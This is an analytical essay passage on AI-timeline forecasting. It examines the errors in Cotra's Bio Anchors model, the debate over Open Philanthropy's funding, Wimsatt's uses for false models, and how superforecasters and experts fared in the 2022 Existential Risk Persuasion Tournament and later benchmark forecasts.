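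The main weakness of this calculation is that it keeps growth constant. Counting from 2020, the old forecast would reach the target in about 2042 at constant growth. Cotra's model gives a date in the 2050s because spending can't keep rising so fast, and once spending growth slows, a mistake about algorithms matters more. Suppose physical computation grows at the rates above for ten years and then at only 1.4-fold a year, an invented figure. The old forecast then takes 34.8 years to reach the target. Using the 16-month figure cuts this to 24.3 years, and using Epoch's rates for the first decade with 3-fold algorithmic progress throughout cuts it to 12.7. The total error is 22 years, much closer to the gap Alexander describes, and 48% of it was avoidable.

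A reasonable estimate of the avoidable share is therefore between a third and a half. Crox's growth rates of 2.5-fold and 12-fold make the error much larger, about 19 years with constant growth. But if algorithms account for 1.3 of the 2.5, the avoidable share is still about a third.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The calculation uses one requirement where Cotra used a distribution, and it ignores AI's contribution to research. Epoch's 3-fold figure is also an estimate, and as Crox notes, it comes from limited data, combines different tests, and can't separate better algorithms from better training data. The 11.7 years is a forecast too, since the period ends in about 2032. If the crossing takes longer, or if transformative AI needs far more than 10³⁵ FLOP, Cotra's error was smaller than calculated here, and her date may not have been too late.

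### Does this rescue the model?

Alexander concludes that correcting two inputs, the growth of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress, would have produced a forecast that seemed "valuable and prescient" six years later. He thinks correcting algorithmic progress alone would have come very close. The simplified calculation supports this, since that change removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. He sees this as an argument against people who think such forecasting is hopeless, but also concludes that one bad estimate can ruin a project whose other parts are good.

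Alexander can reasonably score the model's inputs, because Cotra published her expectations for spending and the price of computation, and people can now compare them with at least five years of data. If he is right that those expectations were close, an important part of the model was accurate in hindsight, regardless of when transformative AI comes. Her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress did not match the data.

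Changing the bad input and then giving the model credit for the new date is harder to defend. Hansen was trying to predict how the climate responds to gases, so he can be partly excused for getting the amount of methane wrong. But Cotra was trying to predict when developers could afford enough effective compute, and the pace of algorithmic progress was part of that question. Replacing her figure for that pace is a good way to check the rest of her calculation, but it can't improve her forecast, because readers in 2020 didn't have Epoch's data.

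Nobody chose which inputs to replace before seeing what date they would produce. This matters because several changes all make the date earlier. Kokotajlo's own inputs had already given about 2030. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten points out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. If each of these corrections is right, all of them belong in the model, which may then give a date that is too early. Alexander partly avoids this problem by using Epoch's figures for every growth rate, including the ones that made little difference. But he leaves the requirement unchanged, while the 2030 forecast he cites depends on changing it.

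The two comparisons also use different standards. Hausfather and colleagues compared projections with thermometer readings, while Alexander compares the new date, 2030, with current expectations, saying it matches "the current vibes". This is like correcting the emissions in a 1988 projection for 2050 and calling it a success because it matches what climatologists now expect for 2050. Current expectations aren't independent of the corrected model either, since many people expect AGI soon because they have seen the same rapid growth in computation and algorithms. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's uncorrected model will have given the better date, perhaps because two errors cancelled, as they did for Mitchell.

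This leaves the anchors, which Yudkowsky considered the worst part of the report. Running Davidson's model doesn't test them independently, because, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes, he set the computation needed for AGI by the same method as Cotra. Crox replaced that number with an estimate based on what AI could already do, which was far lower than Davidson's. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, the LessWrong reply to Alexander, argues that estimating the requirement is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. One commenter there counters that her mistake doesn't undermine the method. Neither could compare Cotra's estimate with an observed requirement.

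Alexander argues that the shortest of the horizon anchors is already ruled out, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person seconds, and are getting through tasks that take hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. He relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra's effective horizon is about feedback during training. A model might learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks, so we can't infer from its ability to do those tasks which horizon its training required.

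A better test would compare Cotra's anchors with the effective compute that developers have used. At 10.7-fold growth a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs passed the median of her lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, in about 2025. They would reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2031. If an anchor is right, a training run at its median has an even chance of being large enough for transformative AI. If developers pass that median without building transformative AI, the odds of that anchor against a much higher one should fall by about half. This has already happened for the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%.

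## What others built on the report, and what it may have cost

When people asked Kokotajlo for his views on timelines, he used to first ask whether they had read Cotra's report. If they hadn't, he explained her framework and why he thought every discussion of timelines should start from it. If they had, he went straight to his disagreements. He thought her estimate of the computation required was much too high, and he worried that the requirement might fall faster than she projected. He also wanted to use the model to forecast a different event, the point after which it would be too late to do much about the risks. A commenter quotes this routine in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

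Kokotajlo compared the framework to a physical model of the climate, and its rivals to extending a graph of past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He therefore objected when people averaged Cotra's date with one from another method, and thought they should start with her model and adjust it for whatever it left out. The comparison is too generous to Bio Anchors, because climatologists can check their physics against temperature readings and Cotra had no similar check for her anchors. But it explains why he could reject her date and still say, as someone remembers from a 2022 talk, that he stood on her shoulders.

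Two people in the thread doubted this. One found it weird that Kokotajlo gave Cotra so much credit, because his later models were "obviously not building on" hers. The other, Yudkowsky, thought that a method that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo said the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that they still play a central role in his forecasts and promised to say so more prominently in future.

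### The price of an earlier date

Whether the model gives both dates "equally well" depends on what a user has to assume to get each one. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that developers can afford 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, that this doubles every year, and that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year. The user then has to set the requirement at about 10²⁸ FLOP to get 2030, and at about 3 × 10³⁶, or 200 million times as much, to get 2050. Someone who moves the date by twenty years therefore has to defend either a change that large in the requirement or a different rate of growth.

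Yudkowsky's objection is strong if both claims are equally easy to defend. That was more or less true for the requirement, since nobody could run an experiment to find out which anchor was right, but not for algorithmic progress, where anyone could look up measurements. Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra mainly about the requirement, so he was relying on judgment where the data constrained him least.

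That doesn't show that his intuition came first. To find out, he could have written down a date before opening the spreadsheet, then chosen each input without looking at the result. He doesn't mention doing this, and he says the influence is hard to attribute exactly. The model's users also still disagreed about the date. Kokotajlo got about 2030 from it and Hobbhahn 2036, while Karnofsky, who considered it the most informative forecast available, had a median of about 2060.

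### Signs of a contribution

If one person expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2050, they can argue for a long time without learning why they disagree. One sign that a model has helped is that they can name the number they disagree about. Bio Anchors helped Kokotajlo and Cotra do this, and it has continued to help others do the same.

In the thread, for example, a commenter copied out what Cotra had assumed about algorithms for each anchor, including a rate of improvement and a ceiling. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the 2020 requirement by at most about 100-fold for the short horizon, 1,000-fold for the medium horizon, and 10,000-fold for the long horizon.

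Alexander's claim that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would nearly have fixed the forecast holds only if the user also raises these ceilings. At Epoch's rate of threefold a year, algorithms improve 1,000-fold in a little over six years. If they then stop improving, growth in physical computation has to supply the other nine of the twelve powers of ten, which takes about 20.3 years from the start at the old forecast's rate. The old forecast took 21.6 years, so correcting the rate alone shortens it by little more than a year. Without a ceiling, the corrected forecast takes 13.1 years. Readers can work this out in an afternoon because Cotra published her assumptions.

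There is less evidence that the report changed people's minds. One commenter recalled that many people in the effective altruism movement had even longer timelines in 2020, and that Cotra argued fairly strongly against giving much probability to dates after 2100. On this account, she moved people in the right direction. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the report did. According to this commenter, some of their close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had a median of 15 years at the time. Both recollections may be right, because a median of 2050 would lead someone who expected AI in 2100 to expect it sooner, and someone who expected it in 2032 to expect it later.

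Another sign is a later model that can't work without the earlier one. Davidson's extension qualifies because he used Cotra's method to set the computation needed for AGI, and his model has no endpoint without that number. It is harder to tell whether Kokotajlo's later work depends on Cotra's. A commenter points out that the computation forecast behind AI 2027 follows a similar procedure to Cotra's, tracking who makes the chips, how they make them and who will pay. But someone who had never heard of Cotra might do the same. The participant who found crediting Cotra weird may be right that the equations didn't come from her report, even though Kokotajlo learned to ask the question there.

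We can mostly only guess what would have happened without the report. People could arrive at earlier dates without it, since staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had drawn curves with medians around 2034 three years before. There were fewer public arguments for those dates. Someone in the thread recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the foundation, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous. If such caution was common, Cotra gave outsiders an argument they could correct while better-informed people kept theirs private. But Moravec had compared computers with brains decades earlier, and someone would probably have repeated the exercise with modern data before long. The report most likely brought this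 work forward by a few years.

### How a false model can help

Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could build something sound on Cotra's work would be too strong as a general rule. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), William Wimsatt argues that a scientific model's falsity is often essential to its usefulness, with gene mapping as his main example.

In 1913 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant assumed that genes sit in a line along a chromosome, and that the further apart two of them are, the more often inheritance separates them. If gene B lies between A and C, the separation rates should add up:

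R(AB) + R(BC) = R(AC).

For genes close together, they did. For distant genes, R(AC) was too small, and the shortfall grew with the distance. The model was false, but its errors were regular enough to suggest a cause. Chromosomes exchange segments, and if two exchanges happen between the same pair of genes, the genes end up together again and the researcher counts no separation. J. B. S. Haldane later worked out what would happen if exchanges occurred at random:

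R = ½(1 − e^(−2D)),

where D is the distance on the map. At a distance of 0.05, the separation rate is 4.8%, almost what simple addition implies. At 0.5, it is only 32%. Sturtevant also found fewer double exchanges at short range than chance would produce, and concluded that one exchange hinders another nearby. In each case, researchers found a missing cause by looking at where the simple model failed.

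Wimsatt says this doesn't work for every false model. People must be able to trace an error to a particular part of the model, so that they can replace that part and keep the rest. He thinks they usually can if the model idealises something or leaves out a cause. If many of the things the model describes don't exist, so that it gives what he calls a "totally wrong-headed picture of nature", they will usually do better to look elsewhere.

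Kokotajlo treats Bio Anchors as incomplete, and Yudkowsky treats it as wrong-headed. Kokotajlo has a good case about the half of the model that covers the growth of affordable computation and algorithmic progress, where critics have traced errors to individual numbers and replaced them. Yudkowsky has a good case about the other half, the anchors. Nobody has been able to correct those in the same way, because nobody has observed how much computation TAI takes. If we can't learn that from brains, there may be no individual number to correct in that half of the model.

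Wimsatt lists twelve uses for false models. These are the ones that bear most closely on Bio Anchors.

| Use | Does it apply to Bio Anchors? |
|---|---|
| Starting point for a series of more realistic models | Yes: Davidson added AI's effect on its own development |
| Baseline for measuring the effect of something left out | Yes: by Alexander's account, that addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043 |
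| Source of new tests, or of clues about which features matter | Partly: it drew attention to algorithmic progress, but the anchors remain untested |
| Challenge to a favourite hypothesis | For readers who expected AI much later |
| Two false models that mark the ends of a range | Barely: the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 powers of ten apart |
| Several false models that agree on a result | Weakly: the anchors share their assumptions about spending and computer prices |
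| Template whose errors reveal a missing cause | Not for the date, until TAI arrives |

The report's clearest uses have been in work on the model itself. That is a contribution, but people can refine a model for years without learning more about the world. Geneticists could keep testing their models against fruit flies, whereas people who build on Bio Anchors have data on chips, budgets and algorithms but none yet on the quantity they most want to know.

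*Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, a paper about military combat models, lists a modest use for a bad model as a bookkeeping device, which condenses a mass of data and gives people a reason to improve the data. The paper ranks its six uses roughly by how easily people can abuse them as rationalisations, and puts this one first, as the safest. Cotra's spreadsheet fits the description. Epoch has since measured the rate of algorithmic progress, which she had to guess, but her guess may not have prompted the measurement.

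### The charge about funding

Yudkowsky's complaint about harm is mainly about money. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith represented the foundation's view. Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky understood from the staff that this outlook would decide whether his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got funding.

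Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or a much higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Internal discussion of such views didn't count. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he explains that he chose this cut-off because ChatGPT changed which opinions would lower people's status, so later statements are poor evidence of what anyone had been willing to act on.

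Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the foundation based its decisions heavily on whether they would be good if AI came within 30 years or the risk was above 10%. He had the impression that most of its AI safety funding went to work aimed at such scenarios. Many staff thought these scenarios were easier to influence, and many thought they were likely. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036. Karnofsky wrote that without this belief, the foundation would probably still have made AI one of its causes, but a lower priority.

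Shlegeris also distinguished the influence of a scenario from the influence of people who think it likely. Suppose a funder accepts Cotra's 18% chance of TAI by 2036, and thinks a dollar does five times as much good if TAI comes that early. The early scenario then gets a weight of 0.90 (0.18 × 5), against 0.82 for all later ones, so a funder who fully believed the report could reasonably put more than half the budget into work that assumes short timelines.

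This is a good answer to the charge that the 2050 median determined the grants. It doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky, who had asked whether people who disagreed with the median had power. Shlegeris says many staff did, but backs up only part of his account with documents. A list of grants from 2016 to 2022, with the scenario each was meant for, would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

Yudkowsky thought the distinction made things worse. He expected that when funders tell researchers the danger is probably remote but ask for some papers about it just in case, the resulting papers will do net harm. He attributed this partly to who applies for such money and partly to researchers knowing what their funder wants to hear, and said he couldn't estimate how much each contributed.

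The defender of Bio Anchors, who had worked at a centre that the foundation funded, gave evidence against this. He once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and was frustrated when they refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to adapt to their beliefs. He accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway, and that some communities deferred a lot to the foundation, though he thought this was more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money. He thought people on LessWrong deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons. His concession about deference matters more than the dispute over grants, because people can be misled by a report even if its sponsor spends its money well.

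Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for changing its views on AI. He said that all the money predictably went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. A reader of the foundation's announcement of the 2023 winners complained that it seemed to be "updating away from the problem being urgent". Open Philanthropy had warned there that the winning entries didn't represent its settled taste in research. Someone in the thread added that the foundation had taken over the contest after the original sponsor, FTX, collapsed, and hadn't seemed excited by the results. It is hard to learn much from who won without knowing what the losing entries argued.

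The foundation was also preparing a forecast with shorter timelines, Davidson's report. An engineer who worked on it says that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared, though it came out two months afterwards. So the foundation was already funding work that undercut Cotra's date while that date still seemed respectable, rather than following the fashion after ChatGPT.

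Kokotajlo advised everyone to start from Cotra's model, but the more people did so, the less evidence their agreement would have provided. Nobody in the thread put a number on this effect. If ten forecasters use the same structure and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters.

### Predictions and decisions

Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, accepted that his timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but denied that this made his decisions bad. He said he could easily think of people who made good decisions about something they predicted poorly, and of others who predicted it very well but decided badly.

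He compared himself to a trader, who works much harder on whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge than on the full range of possible future prices. Likewise, he often tried to do only as much forecasting as a good decision required. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He says he spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

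He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for technical research on making AI safe and less for policy. Some wanted to maximise the amount of money given out. He didn't wish he had done more of that, even if AGI was a year away.

The general argument is right, and it is the counterpart of the research on outcome bias. A bad forecast is weak evidence of a bad decision if the decision didn't depend on it. But some decisions do depend on the forecast. Someone who would act at a 10% chance doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 15% or 50%, but does need to know that it isn't 1%. The median also matters for how fast to spend, because a funder has much more reason to save money for better opportunities later if it expects TAI around 2060 rather than 2031. If Cotra's date harmed the foundation's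 decisions, it was probably in how fast it spent, since planning for short timelines as one possibility among several doesn't settle how much to keep in reserve. Karnofsky is also judging his own choices, and his examples are ones he still thinks he got right.

Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had contradicted him with comparably specific statements and now looked more correct. Yudkowsky had implied short timelines, but vaguely. Karnofsky credited Kokotajlo, who he now thinks was closer to the truth in an earlier exchange between them. Their views are easy to compare partly because Kokotajlo had stated his in probabilities and dates. The verdict is provisional because it rests on Karnofsky's current expectation of TAI by about 2031.

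### The best available argument

The foundation's defenders call the support for the model weak, so they also have to explain why anyone should have given the model much attention. One participant doubted that people should greatly change their views, or invest heavily, because of a crazy argument, even if it is the best one available.

This participant argued that crazy arguments turn up whatever the truth is, and also that when people know very little about a subject, they haven't thought of most of the explanations that might be right. A new model describes one of these explanations, which may be the clearest anyone has and still be very unlikely to be true. It can help people think of better ones, but it shouldn't change their overall forecast much.

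A formula makes the disagreement easier to locate. If w is the probability that the model is broadly right, a reader's new forecast is

w × (the model's forecast) + (1 − w) × (the reader's old forecast).

Suppose that a reader's vague guess was an 8% chance of TAI by 2036, and the model gives 18%. The reader should move to 8.5% if the model's weight, w, is 5%, and to 12% if w is 40%. The model could be the best available in either case, because its rank among its rivals doesn't determine w.

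The defender's reply narrowed the disagreement. By "best" he had meant the argument that should change people's views most, even more than their own sense of how close AGI is. He agreed that if Bio Anchors were merely the clearest or most detailed model, a large update would usually be a mistake. But he gave it a "medium" probability of being a good framework, so he and the other participant disagreed about w. He had few ways to support his estimate. Comparisons between natural and artificial objects might have supported it, but they would have taken a lot of work, and he thought the few people able to do it had better things to do, such as Davidson's extension.

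He also distinguished changing one's beliefs from acting. Doing nothing is a choice too, so a funder may have to rely on a weak argument if it is the best one available. He thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt the model's distribution directly, to fail to look at other arguments, or to do things that would be very harmful if the model were somewhat wrong. He considered it one of the foundation's great strengths between 2016 and 2020 that it saw a few arguments with some slight connection to reality, concluded that AGI might well come within two decades, and put a lot of effort into preparing for it.

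That praise is reasonable, but Cotra's report deserves little of it because it came at the end of the period. Karnofsky had published his 10% figure four years earlier, and the defender himself noted that the foundation's bet wasn't based only on Bio Anchors. If the report wasn't the reason for the foundation's best decision and, as the foundation's staff maintain, didn't control its grants, then it did less good and less harm inside the foundation than one would think from the argument about it.

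### What a label could have done

Many writers on LessWrong begin a post by stating how sure they are of it. Yudkowsky probably wouldn't have objected to one such statement, "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday".

Biologists who study evolution use a similar label. They often build what they call a neutral model, which leaves out natural selection. Wimsatt says they often know its assumptions are false, and use it as a baseline to find out whether selection is needed to explain what they see. Calling the model neutral is a way to warn other biologists not to read it as a description of nature.

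Cotra couldn't honestly have used Yudkowsky's wording, because she offered her dates as a rough central estimate. Her report already included milder warnings, such as the word "draft" in the title and her admissions about algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky doesn't think such hedges help. He compares them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. Shlegeris thought the comparison was unfair, because the foundation was also one of the main organisations preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

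The label "obviously wrong" would also not have helped readers find the error. A label that named the weakest part would have been more useful by Wimsatt's test. Cotra could have written, next to the median on the first page, that the median depended heavily on a rate of algorithmic progress she had hardly researched, and that the rate measured in her main source was faster.

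## The 2022 forecasting tournament

Cotra relied on her own judgment to weight her anchors. An obvious alternative is to gather people with good forecasting records, pay them to be accurate, and have them argue with specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, did this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). There was more reason to trust this procedure than Cotra's spreadsheet, but most of the participants badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

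### The forecasters and the rules

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 experts. The Good Judgment Project originally gave the title of superforecaster to the top 2% of its volunteers, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). The experts mostly worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Some specialised in AI, others in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

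*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the exchange worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Teams also wrote summaries of their arguments. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon enough for prizes to motivate participants, so it also offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

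Taking part was hard work. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusual in other ways too, since about 42% of the expert sample had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

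Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. There were exceptions on particular questions. For example, the experts initially forecast much higher AI training costs than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after discussion, which probably made them less accurate.

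### What they expected from AI

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparably profound effect. For TAI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 3.75% and the experts' was 16%. TAI here meant a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, a slightly lower threshold than Cotra's 20% to 30%.

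These answers don't fit together well. Hadshar and the institute point out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if the same people had answered both questions coherently, the median for 2100 couldn't be lower than the median for 2070. The experts' answers were further apart, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

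Hadshar also put the superforecasters' predictions about prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model. The model then gave a median date of about 2090 for TAI and a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. That chance was roughly nine times the superforecasters' own figure, so they evidently didn't believe the model. Nobody can score their 2070 forecast yet, but they also made predictions that people can now check.

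### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
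| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, these figures are most naturally read as probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised about equally often in each direction, so over many benchmarks the figures should average about 50%. The superforecasters' three benchmark figures were all 20.1% or lower. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three figures that low less than 1% of the time (0.201³ = 0.008). The experts' figures were all 43.5% or lower, which would happen 8% of the time. But general progress in language models raises all three scores, so the questions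 weren't independent, and bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these percentages suggest.

Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may come as much from specialists' optimism about their own field as from insight.

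Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, the median didn't beat the trend formula, and the evidence that it beat the no-change formula was weak.

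### One per cent or five?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky uses the Olympiad as an example of what happens when forecasters know what a funder wants to hear. He writes that a funder can hire self-described superforecasters and "get back 1% probability on AI IMO gold by 2025". A commenter replied that the tournament's report gave 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the date of AI gold, so they must have put the probability of gold by 2025 at 5% or more.

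The institute's later figure is 2.3%, so Yudkowsky's number was too low and the reply's was too high, each by slightly more than a factor of two. The figures in the two reports needn't conflict. Someone whose 5th percentile is 2025 gives a 5% chance of gold by some point in that year, and the institute had to convert such answers into a probability for a result that came in July.

According to the commenter, Yudkowsky forecast 16% and Paul Christiano 8%. The result therefore shifts the odds by about 7 to 1 in favour of Yudkowsky over the superforecasters, and by 3.7 to 1 in favour of the tournament's experts over the superforecasters. This is stronger evidence about AI forecasters than most single outcomes provide, though all these forecasters thought gold was unlikely.

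It is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation. The commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's staff expected much faster progress than the superforecasters did, so forecasters who wanted to please the foundation should have predicted faster progress than they did. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might have signalled that it wanted disagreement, but only in the direction of slower progress. He also said he should move somewhat towards the simpler view that the superforecasters had honestly been worse at forecasting AI than the foundation. The commenter replied that it was just as easy to suppose the foundation wanted forecasters to be more extreme than itself, so that it would look moderate.

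### The cost of the largest training run

The same commenter contrasted Cotra's projection of a $1 billion training run by 2025 with the superforecasters' forecasts of $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Hadshar confirms the $1 billion and the $35 million. She calculates that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, which would raise $35 million to about $300 million by 2050. The tournament's report classes 2030 forecasts below $110 million as the lower ones, so a median of about $100 million is also plausible.

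The contrast is a little unfair to the superforecasters. Their figure was for a year earlier than Cotra's, and by 2022 Cotra had become less confident of a $1 billion run. She also expected the most expensive run to be unreleased and to cost perhaps two to eight times as much as those the public knew about. The tournament's question covered unreleased models too, but some forecasters lowered their forecasts because the most expensive runs might stay secret. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that Cotra's short-term projections had been too high. She had projected a $20 million run by the end of 2020, when GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, and an $80 million run a year later.

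Even so, spending passed the superforecasters' 2024 median a year early. Hadshar's companion post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, gives an Epoch estimate of $60 million for the largest training run of 2023, which matches the experts' median for 2024. Cotra's $1 billion was still 17 times Epoch's figure, and spending would have had to quadruple in each of the next two years to reach it. Developers seldom publish these costs, so it is hard to say exactly how close she came.

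The forecast for 2030 looks much worse. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. A $100 million training run would cost 0.3% of that.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on the input that Alexander blames for most of her error. They expected the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, whereas she assumed 2 to 3.5 years for TAI. Epoch later estimated 0.75 years. The comparison is loose because image recognition is a much narrower task, but it does show that the forecasters weren't pessimistic about every aspect of AI.

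### After the first surprise

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had begun a similar experiment in 2021 by commissioning forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the results fell in "the far right tail" of their forecast distributions.

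Steinhardt discusses the experiment in the *Contradict my take* thread. Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts, which came from the forecasting company Hypermind. In retrospect, he thought these forecasters either weren't especially good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. As a check, he had also worked with some very good forecasters who focused on AI, and the predictions they registered in advance were also too low. Steinhardt says MATH surprised basically everyone. Unlike the others, the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on.

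This is a useful test of soundness because it depends on how forecasters responded to the news, not on whether they foresaw a jump that nearly everybody missed. The tournament took place in the middle of Steinhardt's experiment, and its superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH score only a 9.3% chance. Some may have adjusted, but the group as a whole didn't adjust enough.

In the same thread, commenters noted that forecasting sites popular with people who work on AI seemed to do better than superforecasters on this subject. Forecasts for 2025 also suggest that people can do better. Epoch AI has reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had fairly little professional experience, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

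| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
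| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters erred in both directions, as we would expect of well-calibrated people. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, underestimated Cybench scores and revenue, and were almost exactly right on two other benchmarks. Their task was easier than that of the tournament's participants because they were forecasting only one year ahead and had seen two more years of progress. The survey is therefore evidence that people don't inevitably underestimate AI, but not that enthusiasts forecast better than superforecasters.

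Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the miss on that benchmark. Epoch doubted that flawed questions had kept scores near 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%.

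The revenue miss is harder to explain, because the survey's outdated starting figure does not fully account for it. That figure was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Some specialists also still seem to underestimate capabilities, including the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, according to the institute itself.

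### What a good record is worth

It was reasonable in 2022 to consult superforecasters about AI, because they had beaten thousands of other people on difficult questions and most individual AI experts had no comparable record. The designers also acknowledged the limits of tournaments. Three months before this one started, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament accuracy depends on clear, tightly defined questions, which real problems seldom resemble.

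The forecasts went wrong on a subject that was changing much faster than the subjects on which most superforecasters had built their records. Neither warning covers this problem. A score on MATH is precisely defined, and the answer came within about two years, close to the range in which superforecasters had proved themselves.

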